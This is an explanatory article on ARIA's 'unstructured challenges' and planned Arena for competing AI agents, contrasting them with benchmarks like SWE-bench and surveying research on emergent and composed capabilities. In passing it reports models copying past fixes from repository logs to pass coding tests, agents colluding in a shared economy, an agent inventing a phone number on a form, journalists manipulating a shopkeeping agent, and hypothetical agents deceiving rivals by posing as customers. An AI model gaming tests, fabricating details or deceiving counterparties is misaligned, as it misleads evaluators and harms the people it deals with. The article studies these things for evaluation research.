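# Unstructured challenges for cyber-physical AI agents

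## What is an unstructured challenge?

An unstructured challenge is an open-ended test in which several AI systems share a complex environment and each pursues a simple goal, such as profit, without being told how to achieve it. In a business challenge, for example, an AI system has to sell a product that combines software with something physical. It deals with suppliers, manufacturers and customers, and is scored on its profit and loss statement. It can haggle or pay the asking price, buy stock early or late, and sell to many people at a low price or to a few at a high one. The organisers don't know which choices would earn the most.

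The business example and the term come from *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. Its writers are Alex Obadia, who directs the programme, and Nicola Greco, a cryptography researcher who advises it. They start from what economists call transaction costs, the costs people bear when they deal with one another, which include finding the right partner, settling terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Obadia and Greco think AI is lowering these costs fast, because people will be able to send AI systems to do this work for them.

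The other side's system may lie, pry or cheat. So the programme, which has a budget of nearly £50 million, funds tools and theory for secure dealings between AI systems that have no reason to trust each other. It also pays for a testing ground, the Arena, because Obadia and Greco doubt that a tool can be secure if nobody has attacked it under live conditions. They leave it to the rest of the industry to make the systems more capable or align them with their users' goals. They believe work on coordination can start without waiting for either.

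### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called its harness, turns that text into actions, such as sending an order to a supplier. The harness also passes the supplier's reply back to the model, stores notes from previous weeks and holds the agent's standing instructions. Two teams can put the same model into different harnesses and get agents that run a shop very differently, so a good or bad result can't be attributed to the model alone.

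A cyber-physical system joins software to machines, sensors or materials, so that digital decisions have physical effects. Examples include robots, self-driving cars and automated warehouses. An agent that sends the wrong file to a cutting machine spoils a sheet of metal, and it cannot undo the damage by correcting the file.

The reward signal is the quantity used to score an agent's outcome. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a system over many trials so that it collects more of some reward. In a challenge, the reward can simply be a tally at the end, so a challenge can rank agents by profit even if nobody used profit to train them.

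The strategy space is the set of all plans an agent could follow, including how it would respond to what others do. Part of one plan might be to charge five pounds until a rival goes below four, then drop the product and sell repairs. The space is large even without rivals. An agent that picks one of ten prices every day for thirty days has 10^30 possible price lists, before counting other decisions such as which supplier to use.

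### ARIA's definition

In an appendix to its thesis, ARIA sorts challenges into structured and unstructured ones. An unstructured challenge puts agents into a complex, open-ended environment "where the strategy space is vast and likely computationally intractable". Intractable means no computer could work through all the options in a useful amount of time. The reward may be as simple as profit or completing a task, but many strategies can earn it, and no one knows which is best.

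The stated purpose is to find out whether "generalised capabilities emerge and compose in ways we didn't explicitly design for". Capabilities compose when an agent uses them together to get a result that none of them could achieve alone. For example, an agent that can read a sensor log, write a firm letter and operate a payment system might notice from the log that a shipment got too warm, withhold the payment, and cite the log in a letter to get a discount. It is harder to judge whether nobody planned this, because that depends a good deal on who "we" are. A competing team might have designed its agent to do this even if ARIA had not.

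A structured challenge, by contrast, has a clearly specified goal and measurable criteria for success, though the best strategy may be hard to carry out. ARIA's examples include getting a user's complete security policy (the rules about what an agent must not reveal or allow) in as few rounds of questions as possible, and reaching a deal that benefits both sides within a tight limit on time or text. They also include choosing the right cryptographic protocol from a library and configuring it correctly, and producing unforgeable proof that a robot did what it reported doing. Challenges like these let ARIA track progress on one capability at a time.

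That description leaves the line between the two categories looking blurry. A measurable score can't be what separates them, because profit is a clear goal and easier to measure than the completeness of a security policy. In ARIA's own borderline case, two agents each hold a private list. They earn points for finding the entries that the lists have in common, and lose points if either agent learns anything else. Nobody mentions cryptography to them. The task sounds open-ended, but ARIA classes it as a structured challenge, apparently because the designers already know the solution. It is essentially private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the overlap between their lists and learn nothing else.

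The agent doesn't know the answer to that puzzle, but the examiner does. The examiner can therefore go through the agent's transcript (the full record of its messages, tool calls and results) and see how close the agent came, or whether it found the answer by luck. The business challenge has no answer to compare the transcript with. The examiner has only the agent's profit, the other agents' profits, and whatever a human reader can learn from the transcript.

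The distinction is still one of degree. ARIA's structured category also includes a contest in which agents play unfamiliar games with some information hidden. Perhaps nobody knows the best way to play a game that is new to everyone, but its rules define winning and the legal moves. A business, by contrast, has far looser limits on its own moves and those of its opponents.

Besides the autonomous business, ARIA gives three examples of unstructured challenges:

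- **Secure scientific replication:** an autonomous laboratory discovers a new method and has to teach it securely to a competitor it doesn't trust, which then replicates the work independently.
- **Collaborative manufacturing:** robotic agents organise themselves to build a novel object out of components from a supply chain that may be hostile.
- **Disaster response with compromised agents:** competing robot teams map a disaster site together and sort victims by urgency, while some of the agents pass on false information.

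All of these examples involve distrust. The laboratory needs its competitor, and the rescue robots need each other's maps, but each could be harmed by relying on the other party. ARIA names the profit and loss statement as the reward for the business but doesn't name one for the rescue, so somebody would still have to decide how many points correctly sorting a victim is worth relative to an accurate map. ARIA says it is still exploring all of its examples, structured and unstructured, and that they are "not commitments". It expects the final set to come from community suggestions, early tests and further research.

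### How the idea changed between versions

The first version of the thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* of 17 November 2025, had three kinds of challenge, in ascending order of size, rather than these two categories. Component-level challenges each isolated a single ability and were meant to be easy to think up, host and enter. End-to-end challenges tested whether agents could combine several security techniques under realistic or even exaggerated constraints. Obadia and Greco's example was Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic put an agent in charge of a real vending machine. The largest was a single flagship challenge, which they called the ultimate end-to-end challenge and a North Star for the whole field.

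They listed eight candidates for the flagship, and the four unstructured examples came from these. The "fully autonomous corporation" became the autonomous business. The laboratory that teaches its rival and the search-and-rescue teams were kept with small changes. Collaborative manufacturing appears to combine two candidates, one about assembling a precise product from parts supplied by an untrusted supply chain and the other about robotic arms that build an unseen object without a shared blueprint. The other three have no direct successor. One was a general exercise in agents teaching each other, which overlapped with the laboratory candidate. In another, government and private agents had to neutralise a threat inside a compromised facility. The last was a handover between autonomous agents in a high-containment biology laboratory.

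Between the two versions, ARIA funded a round of short exploratory projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on them, some looked at the design of the Arena. Version 2.0 of the thesis, released on 10 February 2026, replaced the three tiers with the structured and unstructured categories.

The November tiers sorted challenges by how many abilities an agent had to combine, while the February categories sort them by whether people know what a good solution looks like. That is why the private-list puzzle and the unfamiliar games, both end-to-end challenges in November, could be classed as structured in February. In November ARIA wanted to know whether agents could combine security techniques that the organisers had in mind. By February it was also asking about combinations that the organisers had not thought of. ARIA's change log gives no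 reason for the regrouping and records only that ARIA updated the details of the Arena, so this reading is based on comparing the two texts.

ARIA still intends to choose one unstructured challenge as the programme's North Star, or symbolic goal. This would be a large-scale demonstration that cyber-physical agents can coordinate to do something useful in the real world while others try to stop them. ARIA will choose the challenge once the programme has matured and early Arena results are in. The November version followed a similar order, with five milestones running from measuring what agents can do today, through repeated rounds of smaller challenges, to an end-to-end challenge and finally the flagship.

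One profitable business would be enough to demonstrate that agents can run one, but ARIA would need much more than one success to learn which abilities produced the profit or how often the same agents would fail. In the thesis, the North Star is a demonstration, while unstructured challenges in general are tests. Whichever challenge ARIA picks will have to be both.

### The Arena

All this will take place in the Scaling Trust Arena, which ARIA describes on its current *Scaling Trust* programme page as a physical space in the UK where agents run autonomous organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, pay their bills, run machines, and sell real goods and services. Most of the contest is between teams whose organisations try to do well, but there will also be red teams, which earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses in the other agents. ARIA is building the Arena with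 Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

The Arena looks much like the first of the four examples, the autonomous business, but with several businesses taking part. Its agents have an open-ended goal, other agents to deal with and machines to run. On that page, ARIA doesn't call the Arena an unstructured challenge or say that the small economy is its North Star. Beyond measurement, ARIA hopes that pressure from rivals and red teams will make secure dealings emerge as winning strategies, and it offers a prize pool of several million pounds as an incentive to compete.

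The physical space is now central to the description of the Arena, but in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), dated 25 March, the Arena was to begin as a digital platform. Simulations with partly physical conditions would come next, and robots and trusted sensors would be added later where they made the tests better or more realistic. ARIA was looking for one partner to design, build and run the Arena, and set aside about £10 million over three years, with more possible if a partner could justify it.

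The opening date has also moved. Under the March timetable, a first public version would run between July and September, and the production version would go live in October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice advertising the contract, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the launch. ARIA now expects to open in early 2027. The funding page of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* still shows the old date in its archived call, above the new one, and doesn't explain the delay. A possible reason, though only a guess, is that building a room full of machines takes longer than setting up a server.

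ARIA has since released an initial specification and set up a website for the Arena, where it asks for comments. The rules it proposed in March predate the specification and may well have changed. Under those rules, anyone in the world could enter either an ordinary agent or a red team. Each agent would receive a task and a set of security policies, interact live with the others, and get one score for usefulness and another for security. ARIA would enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. Every quarter, it could add or retire challenges, and it would record the current best agents and red teams. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, split among the active challenges, and a grand prize of £1 million each season.

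In its March proposals, ARIA said that it would not impose a particular agent design or a single way for agents to communicate, and that it would not guarantee equal hardware or computing budgets. Leaving the design open suits an open-ended test, because a rule about how to build the agent would narrow the strategies from the start. However, without equal budgets, a team might win because it has more money. ARIA also wanted all results, including transcripts, to become available to everyone under a permissive licence "at some point". This would help other researchers learn from the results, since they would have no known best strategy to compare against and would rely mostly on the transcripts.

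The Arena had not opened by December 2026, so there are no results from it. Greco built a small demonstration version, but it hosts structured challenges, specifically puzzles of the private-list kind. Evidence about unstructured challenges therefore has to come from experiments by others. In March, ARIA pointed bidders to several of these, including Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, which later partnered with ARIA. Agents in the test bargain and sometimes collude in a shared economy.

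## How does such a test differ from a benchmark?

The Arena will host benchmarks and challenges, which ARIA distinguishes by whether other agents take part. In its thesis, ARIA describes a benchmark as a self-contained test that scores an agent, or one of its components, on a specific capability. Anyone should be able to download a benchmark and run it on their own computer. A challenge is a live session between several agents, so nobody can run one alone.

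Under this rule, a challenge can be structured or unstructured. The private-list puzzle is structured, but it counts as a challenge because it takes two agents to play. An unstructured challenge differs even more from a benchmark because it also has no known solution.

### The parts of a benchmark

SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how a benchmark works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that the fix broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. SWE-bench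 Verified, the best-known version, has 500 of these problems.

A benchmark has tasks chosen in advance and something close to an answer key. The problems don't affect each other, the score is the percentage solved, and any laboratory can repeat the test on its own machines. An unstructured challenge lacks most of these features.

In an autonomous business, the organisers set the starting conditions, such as the cash, the product and the rules of trade. The tasks arise from what the agents do afterwards. Agents can therefore face situations that nobody scripted, but the organisers lose control over what the test covers. If no supplier happens to cheat, they learn nothing about how an agent handles cheating.

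Some benchmarks also do without an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. It can be scored because the model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A benchmark needs a reliable way to recognise a right answer, and there is no equivalent of Lean for running a business. Profit shows which agent earned more, but a profit of £4,000 could be close to the maximum or a tenth of it. Because an unstructured challenge doesn't need a way to recognise a right answer, its organisers can set a problem that they could neither solve nor check themselves.

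An unstructured challenge also lacks the independent items of a benchmark. In SWE-bench, failing problem 12 doesn't affect problem 13. In a challenge that involves running a business, an agent that spends too much on stock in its first week has less money in the second, and the mistake may still affect it in the fifth. Real work is more like this, and the agent gets a chance to show that it can recover. But because each day depends on the ones before it, thirty days of trading count as one result rather than thirty.

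A challenge can still produce a single score, such as profit, but a profit figure is harder to break down than a percentage. A benchmark's author can check the individual items and find, for example, that a model failed mostly on database problems. Nobody can divide up a profit that way when every sale depended on buying, pricing and persuasion together. The profit figure does have an advantage, because it counts good bookkeeping for as much as it earns or saves the business. A percentage usually gives every problem equal weight, whether or not anyone needs that kind of problem solved.

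The biggest drawback of a challenge compared with a benchmark is that it is harder to repeat under the same conditions. A laboratory can run SWE-bench on two models a year apart and change only the model. In a challenge, the rivals will have changed too, so an agent may do worse than last year only because they got better. ARIA says it may run challenges several times to obtain statistical significance. This would reduce the effect of luck, but would not correct for rivals' improvement from year to year. That improvement does keep the test from becoming too easy.

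### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A spelling test is a poor measure of writing, even if good writers tend to do well on it.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that AI benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, and test questions leak into training data, both of which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low because an agent may fail on something unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out). Even a correct score may mean less than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that software maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests.

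ARIA's question about unplanned combinations of capabilities is also hard to answer with a benchmark. Someone has to write each benchmark item and decide what counts as passing, and to write an item that calls for a particular combination of abilities, they have to think of that combination first. Writing more items doesn't solve this, because twenty abilities form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in all, and the writer would still have to know which twenty to start with.

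This argument has limits, because an agent can solve a benchmark item in a way the item's author never imagined. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built on the same plan, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' logs of past changes. A copied repair gets the same score as one the model worked out itself, so somebody has to read the transcript to tell them apart. The same is true of an unstructured challenge, which offers more room for such strategies and includes rivals who give an agent reasons to try them.

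Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) go further in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, arguing that predefined tasks, closed environments and narrow metrics stifle emergence, and that researchers should embrace unpredictability. Their position paper is about simulating whole societies, for which a fixed list of tasks is a poor fit, and the argument is weaker for a test of programming. They also list how to evaluate unexpected behaviour as one of the field's open problems. Until somebody solves it, an unpredictable environment may produce interesting behaviour but no usable measurement.

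### Broken tasks and saturated tests

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned. In one case the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for extra features that the description left out.

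The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but that is still about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The best models had solved 80.9% of the benchmark, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and flawed problems could account for a large part of those.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain problems or their official repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't specify, and correctly noted that the parameter appeared in a later release of the software. The flawed tests gave a model that had memorized the official repair an advantage over one that was merely good at programming.

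OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a researcher's final judgement marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the faults lowered scores, as before, while others raised them because the tests accepted incomplete repairs. The pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because its own models compete on these tests, but in this case it was reversing its own advice.

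FrontierMath Tier 4 had a different problem, which was that models solved it. The research group Epoch AI built it from 50 research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. On the revised set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By 12 September Astra had solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

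OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems along with their solutions, but this access doesn't appear to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score. In the one breakdown in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, though with so few problems the difference isn't statistically significant.

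A saturated test can still be valid. FrontierMath Tier 4 may measure exactly what its authors intended, even though its scores no longer separate the best models. But it would be a mistake to read a near-perfect score as evidence of something broader. Astra reached 99.9% (62.7% with a neutral harness) on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers then warned against this reading, saying that their closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

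### Open-world evaluations

The alternative that Kapoor and colleagues propose is to give an agent one long, messy, real task and study closely what it does. They call such tests open-world evaluations, and they place any evaluation on five dimensions:

- whether it runs in a real setting, with live users or services, or in a sandbox
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely
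- whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test
- whether the verdict rests mainly on reading the agent's logs or on a single aggregate score

No single dimension settles the matter. A sandboxed test can still qualify if it fits the rest of the pattern.

The survey covers ten examples from February 2025 to March 2026. In one, an Anthropic researcher had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, but beyond roughly 100,000 lines of code, fixing one fault tended to break something else. In another, a Claude model playing a Pokémon game was stuck in one place for about 80 hours. Human help often decided whether a run succeeded, and cost was not clearly related to difficulty. In many cases the only account came from the people who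 ran the experiment.

Kapoor and colleagues then ran a test, the first in a series called CRUX. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Programming the app was the easy part, and they wanted to see whether the agent could also handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review process that it didn't control. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code and Apple's developer service. They told the agent it was being evaluated.

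The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, with only $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues count only one of these interventions against the agent, which lost track of login details they had given it earlier. They attribute the other four to Apple's rules, their own approval step and a crash of the harness, and they admit that excusing the crash was a judgement call.

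The logs recorded behavior that the outcome alone would not have revealed. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. During the long wait, without prompting, it handed the status checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Nobody had set cost-cutting as a task, so a benchmark of app-building probably wouldn't have measured it. But a single run can't show how often an agent would do either of these things. Apple's approval was also a crude measure of quality, since Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

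On most of the five dimensions, an unstructured challenge like the autonomous business is near the open-world end. It is long and complicated, there is one task or very few, and in ARIA's Arena the goods, machines and payments will be real. Kapoor and colleagues encourage human help because they want to know the most an agent can achieve under favourable conditions. Such help is harder to allow in a contest for prize money, because helping one agent past an obstacle changes the result for all the others, and a rival may have put the obstacle there on purpose. ARIA's scoring is also closer to the benchmark end. Besides the scores for usefulness and security, ARIA plans to use cost and performance across different challenges as secondary measures.

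The largest difference is that none of the five dimensions covers rival agents. Several of the ten surveyed projects used more than one agent, but the agents mostly worked together. In another, the adversaries were human journalists, who talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its stock. An agent's result in the Arena will show what it can do while a red team tries to stop it, which may be far less than it could do in favourable conditions.

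The CRUX test also had a well-known route to success, because people publish apps every day. By ARIA's definitions, this makes it closer to a structured task in a messy setting. It is therefore better evidence of how agents cope with the real world than of whether they find plans that nobody expected.

### The case for benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues spent a thousand dollars and several hours of preparation to get one result. A benchmark of 500 problems gives 500 results. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error from the choice of problems is a little under two percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two models on the same problems is unlikely to be luck. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't rank models cleanly, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other. They also credit benchmarks with giving researchers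 a shared target, which the statistician David Donoho considers a main reason for the field's progress over the past 50 years.

Adamczewski and Bloom similarly argue that although AI systems have recently resolved several open problems in mathematics, these results fall short of a systematic study. In their benchmark, every model works alone on the same 68 problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, scored 3%. Saturation is therefore often a reason to write a harder benchmark rather than give up on benchmarks, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

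Benchmarks are also better at locating a particular weakness. Epoch AI combines many of them into an index, with separate versions for different fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 points to 164, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the two models ran rival shops, their profits might differ for the same reason, or because one had found a cheaper supplier on the first day, and the profits alone would not show which.

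Even the SWE-bench audits partly favour benchmarks, because they show that a benchmark's faults can be found. OpenAI could find the broken tasks because its engineers could inspect each task's description, tests and official repair. A month-long market among agents whose owners have since changed them would be much harder to audit, so unfair advantages might be just as common there and go unnoticed.

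### Choosing between them

A benchmark is the right tool when the evaluator can name the ability being tested and recognise success. For example, it suits a company choosing a model to check invoices, or a developer who has changed an agent's harness and wants to know whether the agent has become worse at negotiating. Even a saturated benchmark can still be useful in such cases, because two models with the same score may differ in cost or reliability.

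An unstructured challenge makes sense when nobody can write the list of tasks, especially when the difficulty comes from other agents with their own aims. It is better suited to finding out what needs measuring than to ranking models. Suppose an agent in the Arena learned a competitor's costs by posing as a customer of the competitor's supplier. Researchers could then write two hundred versions of that conversation and measure how often each model tries the trick and how often it falls for it. In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents can't yet do, then building new benchmarks from them. It also helps to run some benchmarks before a challenge, because an agent that can't read an invoice will lose money in any market, and a benchmark can reveal that problem without a month of trading.

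## What does it mean for capabilities to compose in unplanned ways?

In the warm shipment example, an agent got a discount by combining three capabilities, none of which would have been enough alone. To decide whether such a combination was unplanned, an examiner has to know where the combining took place and whose plans the agent went beyond.

### Where composition can happen

The simplest case is composition within one agent. Suppose an agent that is bargaining with a supplier writes a short program to analyze two years of the supplier's prices. The agent finds that the supplier cuts prices in the last week of each month, so it delays its order until then. It would have missed the pattern if it couldn't program, and it might still have paid full price if it couldn't negotiate. Most experiments on composition concern this case, because a researcher can train and test one model at a time.

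Agents can also compose their capabilities by dividing up work. One agent finds customers, another tracks stock and a third drafts contracts, and together they run a business that none could run alone. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) compares this to science, where people share methods, proofs and instruments and keep recombining them. An examiner who tests each agent separately and finds that none can run a business has therefore learned little about whether the group can.

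An agent's software capabilities can also combine with those of machines. A packing machine may have a camera to spot jams, but an agent could use it to count the boxes on a rival's shelf next door and set its own prices accordingly. This capability depends partly on the equipment, since an agent with the same model and harness but a blurrier camera could not count the boxes.

A single result can involve all of these. In ARIA's example, a laboratory teaches a new method to a competitor. The first laboratory's agent has to combine chemistry with teaching, the competitor's agent has to do its part, and the instruments on both sides have to work. If the replication succeeds, it is true that "the capabilities composed", but this is not very informative without specifying which capabilities they were and which agents or instruments had them.

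### Unplanned by whom?

The "we" in ARIA's definition could mean the trainer (the company that made the model), the builder (who turned it into an agent), or the designer (who set up the test).

The builder's part in combining capabilities is easy to overlook because much of it is in the harness. If a builder puts "check the supplier's price history before you bargain" into the standing instructions, then the builder, not the agent, planned the combination of programming and negotiation, even if the agent carries it out well.

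The challenge designer's surprise is the easiest evidence of an unplanned combination to get, because the designer can report it. It is also the weakest, because a competing team may have planned the combination. An examiner can check for this by reading the team's harness, if the team shares it.

Showing that a combination was new to the trainer is much harder. Training data are vast and mostly unpublished, and they may include a purchasing manager's handbook that explains when to delay an order. The company may also have trained the model on thousands of simulated negotiations where the model could use a programming tool. Even the company's staff might not know whether the training included a particular combination.

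How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. People protecting a market against AI agents will care about a new trick whether or not the agents' trainers expected it, but anyone claiming that models can invent combinations they have never seen needs evidence about how those models were trained.

### What emergence means

ARIA also wants to know whether capabilities "emerge". That term is even less precise, because philosophers, machine learning researchers and people who study groups use it differently.

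The philosophical concept of emergence most useful here is weak emergence, which Mark Bedau defined in a 1997 paper of that name. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but nobody can work it out except by simulating the system. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. Some patterns glide across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement. Bedau calls this weak to distinguish it from strong emergence, in which the whole would have powers that don't follow from its parts at all. Almost any market of AI agents would probably produce weakly emergent prices, because there is no shortcut for calculating them, so weak emergence shows very little about how capable the agents are.

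Machine learning researchers usually use "emergent" in a different sense. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which models scored close to chance below a certain size and much better above it. This definition compares models of different sizes and doesn't require a group or any interaction.

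A third use is for behaviour that appears in a group but not in its members alone, such as a price war between traders. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes experiments in which equivalent language-model agents drew on a shared canvas without a goal, and some came to attract more attention than others. Auber calls the experiments preliminary, and the hierarchy became clear only after he made the agents' accuracy at predicting the canvas visible to all of them.

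All of these can be true of the same challenge, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. If an agent's profits jump when its owner switches to a larger model, that is at most emergence in Wei's sense. It doesn't show that the agent combined anything in a new way.

### Can a sudden gain come from the metric?

The jump itself may be less abrupt than it seems. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains come from how researchers measure performance.

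Suppose a task has 20 steps and succeeds only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*^20.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

A model that improves from 90% to 98% per step gets only about one and a half more steps right on average, but its all-or-nothing success rate rises from just over one in ten to two in three. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing score might conclude that the model had acquired a new ability.

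Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden gains became gradual. They also deliberately made image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them harshly enough.

Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022, but they thought it could only be part of the explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marks are all-or-nothing too, and that the gains look smoother when the score reflects the probability the model gave the right option. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well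 they predict text rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until prediction had improved past a certain point, even with continuous scores. So the metric seems to explain many of the sudden gains, but perhaps not all.

For real tasks, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. A parcel with 18 of its 20 customs fields filled in correctly stays at the border. A rise in the chance of success from 12% to 67% matters greatly to the person waiting for it, even if the model improved gradually. The objection undermines the inference from "success rose suddenly" to "something new appeared inside the model". It is also a reason to record the accuracy of the individual steps, which often makes it possible to predict a jump.

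The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that mistakes are final. But real agents can sometimes check their work. An agent that is right 90% of the time per step and catches half its mistakes is effectively right 95% of the time, which triples its chance of finishing the task. In other cases, an early mistake makes the later steps harder.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's chance of getting a whole task wrong is at most *C* × ε, where ε is its error rate on single steps of the kind it trained on. This limit doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent. For each situation that comes up in the middle of a long task, one can divide the number of times a correct run is expected to meet it by how common it was in the single-step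 training. *C* is the largest of these ratios, so it is smaller when training covers those situations well.

For a task of 20 steps, *C* is normally at least 20. With an error rate of 2% per step and ideal coverage, the model is guaranteed to fail at most 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the steps are independent. If the long task keeps producing situations that were rare in training, *C* grows and the guarantee gets weaker. At an error rate of 10% per step, the guarantee is worthless even with ideal coverage, because it only limits the failure rate to 200%. He and colleagues also show that when a task has several branches whose results have to be merged, even perfect accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee any success on the whole task without further assumptions about the model.

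The *p*^n prediction is a baseline for studying composition. If a model's success rate on the combined task is about that high, combining the tasks adds no difficulty of its own. If the rate is far lower, the model lacks something that the separate tests don't measure.

### Early tests on language models

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models for this kind of shortfall. They asked questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born, which requires finding the year and then the winner. They took the questions for which a model answered both parts correctly on their own, and measured how often it still got the combined question wrong. This share, which they called the compositionality gap, was about 40%. It didn't shrink as the models got larger, although the larger models answered more of the single-fact questions correctly. It shrank when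 the model had to write out the follow-up questions and answer them one by one.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied longer chains by representing each problem as a graph of small calculations that depend on one another. Performance fell quickly as the graph grew. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the models matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training, without having learned a general procedure.

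Other work from 2023 was more encouraging. In Skill-Mix, a test by Dingli Yu and colleagues, the examiner picks a topic and several language skills at random, such as metaphor or a particular logical fallacy, and asks for a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. With a hundred skills there are about 75 million ways to choose five, so most combinations on most topics can't have been in the training data. GPT-4 often managed five skills at once. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal offered a theory of why this might happen. They assumed that a model's errors are spread over skills roughly at random, and showed that as the model gets better at predicting text, it gets better at combining skills. When scaling up halves the avoidable part of the prediction error, the larger model handles sets of 2*k* skills about as well as the smaller one handled sets of *k*.

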